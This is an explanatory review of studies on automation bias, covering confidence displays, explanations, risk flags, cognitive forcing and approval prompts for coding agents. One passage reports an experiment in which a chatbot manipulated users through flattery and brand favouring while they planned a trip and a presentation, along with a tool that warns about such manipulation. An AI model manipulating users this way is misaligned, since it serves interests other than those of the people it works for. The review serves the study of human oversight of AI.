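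The AI was wrong on about 9% of the scans. On those scans, clinicians who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer about 24% of the time, which is the stricter measure of automation bias. Overreliance on all of the wrong advice was at most 33%. These rates are lower than in many of the other experiments, but the confidence display may not be the reason, because no group saw the AI's diagnoses without the display.

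Clinicians were misled most often when the displayed confidence was only 25%. Because the ligament was either ruptured or intact, advice with a 25% chance of being right was a reason to favour the opposite answer. The clinicians had been trained to read the display and warned about this situation. Yet in interviews afterwards, all 20 who were asked denied that the AI had misled them.

The researchers then proposed hiding the advice in the range of scores where it was more likely to mislead than to help. They used the clinicians' own results to find this range, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. To estimate the effect, they replaced each clinician's AI-assisted answers for those scans with the answers the clinician had given alone. The number of misleading cases would fall from 132 to 77, a drop of 41.7%, while the number of corrected mistakes would fall only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes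 would fall from 290 to 265, or 8.6%.

The estimated fall in mistakes was much smaller than 41.7%, though the two figures are easy to confuse. Even that estimate may be too high, because the researchers chose the range and estimated the benefit from the same 200 scans. They did not run a third round with the advice hidden. Clinicians might behave differently if they knew that a blank space meant a difficult scan. They might also trust the remaining advice more, since it would appear to have passed a test.

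Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) later extended this idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They used large hospital datasets to simulate clinicians and AI systems predicting deaths, admissions to intensive care and readmissions, and used a separate auditing model to select which AI predictions to withhold. This improved overall performance when the AI was better than the clinicians, and information about the AI's uncertainty improved the selection. When the clinicians were better, their own judgement was often at least as fair to different groups of patients as the filtered advice. The study supports withholding predictions, but it can't show how real clinicians would react because it only simulated them.

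### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of a confidence signal. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two added cues. Each physician assessed six written cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

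One cue was a general accuracy figure, ChatGPT's score on standard medical tests. The other was a numerical rating of the specific recommendation the physician was reading, shown with a traffic light. Three language models rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. According to the protocol that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was also the model giving the advice. Red meant that the average was lower than ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that all three models rated the recommendation 100%.

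Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in marked the answers against an expert scoring guide. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped under the trial's conditions, although the benefit could be quite small.

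The cause of the effect is harder to identify. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues together, so the general figure might have caused some or most of the effect by making physicians more sceptical. The score also combines several parts of diagnostic reasoning, and the main result does not report overreliance or underreliance. Physicians may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations or written better justifications for the same decisions.

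The traffic light may also have detected errors more easily than it would in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, and GPT-5.1 would probably rate an altered version of its own advice lower than a mistake it had produced itself. Models trained on similar material may also miss the same errors, in which case averaging their ratings would not remove the problem. The general figure almost certainly overstated how reliable the advice in the trial was, because ChatGPT's test score is very unlikely to have been as low as 50%.

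The physicians had time to use both cues, since the protocol allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. A physician can read a coloured light almost instantly, but a red one is only useful if there is time to work through the case again. The protocol also required at least ten hours of training in using language models. The group had studied similarly trained doctors in an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

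### Why a flag weakens when errors are rare

Half of the recommendations in Qazi's trial were wrong, which makes any warning look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a system flags 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases as errors become rarer.

| Advice error rate | Wrong advice flagged | Good advice flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors without a flag |
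|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 86% | 200 |
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 40 |
| 2% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11% | 8 |

The flag is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in all three rows. Its warnings become less reliable because there is more good advice to mark by mistake. If *s* is the share of errors that it catches, *f* the share of good advice that it wrongly marks and *e* the advice error rate, then

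share of flags that are right = *se* / (*se* + *f*(1 − *e*))

A display that was well calibrated in a study with many errors would therefore be badly calibrated in a workplace with few. If "red" meant an 86% chance of an error in the study, it would mean an 11% chance in a workplace with a 2% error rate. Developers would need to recalculate the percentages for each setting and whenever the system or its mix of cases changed.

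A flag that is right only 11% of the time can still be worth having. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer facing a 2% error rate had no reason to check anything. But checking a flagged case would save an average of 0.11 × 0.7 × 60 = 4.6 minutes of rework, well over the two minutes that a check takes. If time pressure makes a check equivalent to four minutes of work and it finds only 35% of errors, it saves 2.3 minutes and the reviewer should ignore the flag. At a 10% error rate, where 40% of flags are right, the same hurried check would save 8.4 minutes, more than enough to justify it.

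This suggests that a confidence display could work in an unhurried study with many errors and fail in a busy workplace with few, even if people respond to it sensibly in both. They may also respond less sensibly over time, since reviewers who find nothing wrong in nine of every ten flagged cases could easily start ignoring the flags, as happens with alerts that block work. The display could also cause omission errors, because people may take a missing flag as a sign that the advice is safe and become less likely to catch the eight errors without one.

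The same arithmetic applies to the trial's result. If the cues helped only on the three cases with wrong recommendations, and all six cases counted equally, the gain on those three would be 15.2 points. At the same benefit per wrong recommendation, the average gain would be about 1.5 points with an error rate of 10% and 0.3 points with an error rate of 2%. Such small average gains might still include some serious mistakes avoided, but they would be very difficult to detect with 72 physicians.

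### When explanations help

An explanation might let reviewers judge the advice directly, without a probability. Results so far are mixed, and a meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cite found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. One large trial shows that an explanation can fail even when it contains clear evidence of a fault.

That trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of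 the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops, 2.3 points after rounding, was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may therefore have prevented some of the harm, but much of it remained.

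The researchers had made the faults easy to see. The University of Michigan gives the example of a biased model that responded to low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. Jabbour told the medical news service MDedge that her team had expected clinicians to notice such explanations and stop relying on the predictions. But a clinician who noticed that the highlighted area was irrelevant would still have had to read the X-ray unaided, and the explanation did not make that any easier.

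Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation's effect on overreliance depends on how much effort it takes to check. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, much as in the checking rule. If an explanation takes about as much effort to check as the task itself, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

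They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. Some people saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake without solving the maze.

The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance on the small and medium mazes but reduced it on the largest. The researchers had correctly predicted a benefit on the largest mazes, but they had also expected one on the medium mazes. Two further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use, for example by replacing the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". Explanations reduced overreliance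 more when they took less effort to check.

Very few explanations at work are as easy to check as a route drawn on a maze, which is wrong if it crosses a wall. A programmer might get something similar from a failing test, or a lawyer from a link to the exact paragraph that supports a claim. But a highlighted patch of lung does not prove a diagnosis right or wrong. The maze results therefore support giving people evidence they can verify quickly much more than they support explaining how a model reached its answer.

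Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The reading times below assume 240 words a minute, and the ranges cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations.

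| Format of the advice | Average length | Reading time | Advice correct | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 63 words | 16 seconds | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five diagnoses | 209 words | 52 seconds | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 47 seconds | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve scores. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow less wrong advice than those who saw the list, but about as much as those who saw the brief answer. Compared with the brief answer, the reasoning mainly reduced underreliance by making radiologists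 more willing to accept correct advice.

Part of the advantage also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it produced reasoning. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It was no longer significant when they included only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where advice made the most difference.

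The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Length may also contribute. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites a 2025 study of 301 people, who trusted language models more when the answers were longer. But the step-by-step reasoning was almost as long as the list and did not have the same effect, so length can't be the whole explanation.

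Reading the reasoning instead of the brief answer would take about half a minute more per case, or ten minutes over the 20 cases. The radiologists had no time limit, but a hurried reader might skip to the diagnosis at the end, which would remove most of the difference between the two formats.

Explanations do not always help more than a simple accuracy figure. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants used an AI system that came with either general performance figures or one of two kinds of explanation. All three groups caught, on average, between 60% and 62% of the infections. This result does not show whether some groups followed wrong advice more often than others.

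### Flags in place of recommendations

Designers can also change how strongly the advice pushes people towards a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommendation with a flag that only described a risk. In the online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man in crisis might become violent. The researchers randomly varied his race and religion.

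Some participants saw a recommendation to call the police. Others saw the same underlying prediction presented as a note that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. The model was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. A comparison group without AI showed no sign of racial or religious bias.

When the biased model gave recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose summary did not mention religion. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. When the same model gave flags instead, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference by race or religion. This small change in wording removed most of the measured effect without adding reading time.

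However, flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For non-experts, the odds ratio fell from 2.87 to 1.18, and the effect was no longer significant. Adam and colleagues measured disparities between groups and did not score each decision as right or wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss of good advice outweighed the protection from bad advice.

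Clinicians were a little more selective than this suggests. They responded to flags from the unbiased model but not from the biased one. Perhaps the extra step from "this man may be violent" to "call the police" let them use their own judgement. But the biased model suggested the police more often, and clinicians may simply have found that excessive.

### The missing workplace evidence

None of these studies introduced a confidence display into live work and measured whether staff then followed wrong advice less often. The physicians in Qazi's trial assessed written cases, Jabbour's and Adam's participants answered online surveys, and the knee-scan researchers and Brown's team estimated the effect of withholding advice without trying it on anyone. Spitzer and colleagues leave field experiments to future research. The case for uncertainty displays at work therefore rests on laboratory results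 and on the assumption that busy staff will use the displays as study participants did.

Routine records may not reveal occasional overreliance on a tool. In a live trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot to see whether physicians copied its assessments. They could not tell the two sets of notes apart better than chance, so physicians evidently did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale. But a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty would leave almost no trace in such a comparison. The trial also did not test a confidence display.

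## Deciding before the advice is shown

Someone who sees a traffic light or a warning can still accept the advice without thinking. Cognitive forcing makes this harder by changing the order or pace of the task. The method began in medicine, with checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in three forms. People either decide before they see the AI's answer and can then change their own, have to wait for the advice, or see it only if they ask.

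Only deciding first makes people commit to an answer. Somebody can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking about the case, or ask for the advice as soon as each case appears. But deciding first takes about as long as doing the task alone, plus the time needed to compare the two answers. If an employer bought the system to save time, this could use up most of the saving. A fixed wait of 30 seconds also adds 50 minutes over 100 cases.

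### Why a first answer should help

The theory starts from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, which may lead a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first to adjust it too little. A reviewer who already has a hypothesis should be able to treat the advice as one more piece of evidence. Buçinca and colleagues add that people seldom think through each recommendation, and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the system. The mere presence of an explanation can strengthen a rule to follow it, because people take the explanation as a sign of competence. Cognitive forcing should interrupt this habit at the moment of decision.

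A first answer also helps people see which advice to doubt, because if it differs from the machine's answer, at least one of the two is wrong. How much a disagreement reveals depends on the person's skill. Write *h* for the share of cases that the person gets right alone and *e* for the advice error rate. If there are two possible answers, and the person and the machine make their mistakes independently, then

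chance that the advice is wrong after a disagreement = *he* / (*he* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *e*))

The table applies this to 100 cases with an advice error rate of 10%.

| Person's accuracy alone | Disagreements | Disagreements where the advice is wrong | Wrong advice that matches the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 6 (14%) | 4 |
| 80% | 26 | 8 (31%) | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 9.5 (68%) | 0.5 |

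When the weakest reviewer disagrees with the machine, the chance that the machine is wrong rises only from 10% to 14%, so that reviewer should usually give way. The strongest reviewer should usually stand firm. Deciding first therefore works like an uncertainty display whose quality depends on the person's own judgement. It gives no warning when the person and the machine make the same mistake, which will happen more often than the table shows if both tend to get the same hard cases wrong. People also need a fair idea of how good they and the machine are to respond sensibly to a disagreement.

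### Choosing what to take off the plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested the three forms on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They picked each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

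Each person answered 24 scored questions, half with one design and half with another. Some designs showed the advice and an explanation straight away. The forcing designs showed the same material after the person gave a first answer, after a 30-second wait, or on request.

| Result | Advice straight away | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
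| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all questions | 35% | 33% | 17% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points. But people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong, and they did no better across all questions than people who saw the advice immediately.

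The figures for the first ingredient suggest that this happened because people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The rounded averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows the familiar trade-off between overreliance and underreliance.

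The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay. It may have been too small to detect a difference, since the researchers split the participants among nine designs, three of which they did not report.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across all the designs, participants who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. An employer who picks the design staff prefer could therefore choose the one that protects them least.

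### When the advice comes first

Several experiments have compared the two orders. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing the recommendation. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. They took about as long as those who saw the X-ray and the AI's reading together.

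The most recent evidence comes from a skin-diagnosis study that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect also appeared among physicians and was especially strong when a language model's written explanation came before their own judgement.

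The article gives no figures for the effect of order. It also reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Order could still affect deference, because deference includes agreeing with good advice. If deciding first makes people agree with the AI less often, the result could be less overreliance, more underreliance, or both. The experiment with radiologists doesn't settle which. Swaroop's puzzle experiments measured overreliance directly and found a clear advantage for deciding first only when people worked against a timer.

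A first answer can also anchor later judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. Sticking to a first answer would help skilled people using a poor system but harm less skilled people using a good one.

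### Heart sounds and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether deciding first would help doctors notice that a system had stopped working properly (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). They asked 48 participants in Germany to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still in training, and only 11 were more experienced.

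Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and gave an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Everybody could replay the recordings as often as they liked, so lack of time does not explain the results. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

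Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, people who had decided first were right on 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Overreliance was therefore 48% among those who decided first and 35% among those who saw the advice first.

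The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this result is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. Based on the published spread, the standard error of the 12.5-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The absence of any benefit is more informative, particularly because the last block was well suited to showing one.

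The participants who decided first had the skill to reject the system's wrong advice. Their unaided first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, and once the system had begun to fail, these answers were more accurate than their final ones. They had often reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing the advice, which is automation bias even by the stricter measure.

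Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Among those who decided first, confidence in the unaided answer had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI fell significantly only by the fourth. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They think the 96% figure may have led people to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI's.

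The formula for disagreements shows how this could happen even to somebody who reasons carefully. Suppose a doctor who is right about 80% of recordings believes the advice is 96% accurate. When they disagree, the advice would seem to have only a 14% chance of being wrong, so deferring to it would look sensible. The sign of a malfunction was the number of disagreements. This doctor should disagree with a 96% accurate system on about two recordings in ten, but with a system that is always wrong on about eight in ten.

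Few participants drew that conclusion. When the researchers asked about the experiment afterwards, only 12.5% (three people in each group) mentioned the decline in reliability unprompted. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable. People who decided first could in principle have kept track of their disagreements with the system, but the screen didn't show a count. A running tally, or occasional feedback on who had been right, might have made the pattern easier to see, though the experiment tested neither.

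The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret. In a clinic, a system is unlikely to go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, but a slower or smaller decline would probably be even harder to notice.

### Skill that people do not use

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that letting people practise alone first did not protect them from a biased system, although they had expected it to. The reason to try this with doctors is that they can abandon right answers, and practice might build up their confidence.

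In their third experiment, 197 people recruited online sorted tissue samples by cell colour, a task the researchers later used to test warnings. One group classified 40 samples alone and then 40 with an AI system. The other group did the reverse. The AI was wrong on ten of its 40 samples, all of the same type.

People who began alone made errors on 7% of the samples of that type. Once the AI was on, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for people who had used it from the start. Many knew the system was unreliable, since about 81% of all participants said they had detected mistakes in its recommendations.

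Practising alone is different from deciding first on each case. After the practice, the AI's label appeared together with the sample, which let people stop using the skill they had just shown. Nobody had to answer before seeing the label, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from asking for a first answer each time. Such a benefit seems more likely here than with the heart sounds, because people who were right 93% of the time alone would have had good reason to trust themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

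The order of the two phases did affect how people performed without the AI. Those who started with it still made errors on 33% of the critical samples after it was switched off, while those who had not yet used it made errors on 7%. Having people start alone at least lets an employer measure their skill before the AI has influenced it.

### Psychiatric emergencies and the willingness to think

A 2026 trial by Vejandla and colleagues tested forcing in decisions where the right answer is less clear than the number of dark cells. Its 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the trial's three forcing designs reduced the bias, particularly among participants low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The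 trial fills a gap, since *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had noted in 2023 that nobody had yet studied how forcing affects psychiatric decisions.

One possible reason is that people may be too unsure of their first impression of how dangerous somebody is to stick to it after seeing a recommendation. If so, the wording of the advice might matter more than its timing. In similar decisions, Adam and colleagues removed most of the measured influence of a biased system by replacing its recommendations with descriptive flags. But this compares separate experiments, and a direct test would have to try both deciding first and descriptive flags on the same cases.

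In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also split their participants into two halves by need for cognition. In the half that enjoyed thinking more, forcing cut overreliance on the first ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* accordingly lists forcing, in its review of earlier work, among the techniques that help people high in need for cognition more than others.

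The evidence for this difference is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who removed the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the half that enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% in the other half. Both increases were significant. The halves differed more on the complete decision, where the share of best answers rose from 2% to 11% and from 3% to 6%, respectively. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the benefits differ.

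Motivation probably matters most when people must ask for the advice, because they then decide how much help to get. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) let 810 people choose whether to consult ChatGPT while judging whether statements about food were facts or myths. How they used it depended on their usual way of making decisions. An "ask for advice" button may therefore slow down people who already like to think for themselves, while people who prefer to hand over decisions may press it every time. A study that only compared people who asked with people who did not could not separate the effect of the button from these differences.

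### Questions in place of a first answer

Deciding first is hard for many of the tasks people now use AI for. Someone who asks a language model to draft a report can't reasonably write the whole report first. Designers have therefore tried other ways to make people think about the output.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing designs in an experiment with 214 people who did writing tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant produced a plan and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

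Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Combining the two kinds of question seemed to give no further benefit and may have been harmful. As in the meal experiment, participants did not prefer the design that worked best. They thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

Asking for more effort did not help in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment. They tested a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations and warns about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. Without the tool, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ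 significantly from either of the other two.

The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it can't show that writing a reply weakened the warning. It also studied manipulation, where a recommendation may serve someone else's interests without being factually wrong. But it doesn't support the idea that extra effort always adds protection. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may take up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, although they did not measure attention.

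Another approach is to withhold part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but less than full explanations did, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note. This fits the earlier maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when they made checking easy. Withholding part of a useful explanation makes people do more work, but that work may not help them find errors.

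These results and the heart-sound experiment suggest that designers should ask people to produce something they can compare with the advice, such as an answer or a list of assumptions. Extra effort without that purpose mainly adds time. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 study of the roles people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing makes automation bias worse, and concludes that whether forcing is suitable may depend on the context.

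### Fitting a first answer into an eye clinic

Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark what they thought of adding such a step to a system they already used. The system looks for signs of eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, outlines any it finds, and colours the edges of each image green, yellow or red depending on how many there are. Patients wait at the hospital, and the doctor has to finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images.

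The researchers interviewed seven doctors and watched three of them work. Doctors spent about 5 seconds on each image when all of a patient's images were green, and about 15 seconds otherwise. But one doctor had seen the system label an image green when it contained a large tumour, which the developers had not designed the system to detect. A doctor who looks only briefly at a green image could therefore make an omission error by missing a problem outside the system's task.

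The software already displayed the ten unmarked photographs before the ten marked ones, but it did not make doctors record a conclusion in between. The researchers built a prototype in which doctors first saw only the unmarked images and entered their own assessment. If they had found a problem, they wrote a short reason before they saw the AI's result. If they had found no problem and the AI had, the prototype then showed them what the AI had marked.

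Six ophthalmologists tried deciding before they saw the advice. Three could not imagine that it would make their diagnoses more accurate. The other three firmly believed it would, but also that it would make them less efficient. One of them called it the best way to work "if I had all the time in the world". Doctors also saw some value in a step that would keep them alert through several hours of screening.

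The extra time is easy to estimate for patients whose images are all green. If hiding the colours made doctors spend 15 seconds on each image instead of 5, a patient with ten images would take 100 seconds longer, and 20 such patients would take about 33 minutes longer. Doctors would spend most of that time on patients who have nothing wrong with them, but they would also have a better chance of noticing the occasional tumour.

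Four of the six doctors thought the part of the prototype most likely to stop them missing something was the AI's second look at images they had passed as healthy. Some thought the written reasons repeated what they already entered in the patient's record. A hospital could reduce this repetition by using the existing record entry as the doctor's first answer and showing the AI's result only after the doctor has saved it.

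This study collected opinions about a prototype, and none of the experiments on deciding first measured how it affected staff decisions in live work. Volunteers who know that researchers are studying their answers have a reason to give a real answer each time. A doctor with a full waiting room could enter "normal" for every patient just to reveal the AI's result, much as people click through approval prompts. The log would still show that the doctor had decided first. To find out whether the step was working, a hospital would have to check how accurate the first answers were, how long doctors spent on them, and how often they changed them.

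## Compulsory checks in daily work

A compulsory check can force a response, but no compulsory check can make someone look at the evidence first. A doctor can, for example, enter "normal" just to reveal the AI's result. The effort of verification (*c* in the checking rule) stays the same, and clicking "approve" is usually the quickest way to get back to work.

Hospitals and airlines have used compulsory checks for decades, so there is far more workplace evidence about them than about confidence displays or deciding before seeing the system's advice. However, much of this evidence concerns problems other than automation bias.

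| Check | What the person has to do | Connection to automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt from an AI agent | Approve or reject an action the agent proposes | Direct: approving a harmful action is a commission error |
| Attention reminder in a partly automated car | Show that they are still attending to the drive | Close: inattention makes omission errors more likely |
| Drug alert | Cancel the order or override the alert | Mostly an analogy: overriding a correct alert is underreliance |
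| Cockpit checklist | Confirm that each item is done | Mostly an analogy: checklists chiefly catch the crew's own slips |

Drug alerts show how people respond to an interruption that is usually unnecessary, and hospital computers have logged these responses for years.

### From first encounter to habit

The clearest recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in a study environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and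 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so overreliance rose as the session went on.

The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early in the session testers approved about five in every six dangerous commands. Many of them may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. The late figure may partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts, because people who approve everything quickly could get through more of them. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

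Developers describe a similar habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves.

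About three-quarters of the respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. People may intend to check risky requests more closely and still fail to notice one.

Warnings can become too familiar. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca without cabin pressure. The warning horn was the same one crews heard in systems tests before every flight, where it concerned the setup for take-off. An article by Ben Berman and Key Dismukes for the Flight Safety Foundation explains that both pilots lost consciousness because they did not identify or react to the problem. The automation kept the aircraft on its programmed route until the fuel ran out.

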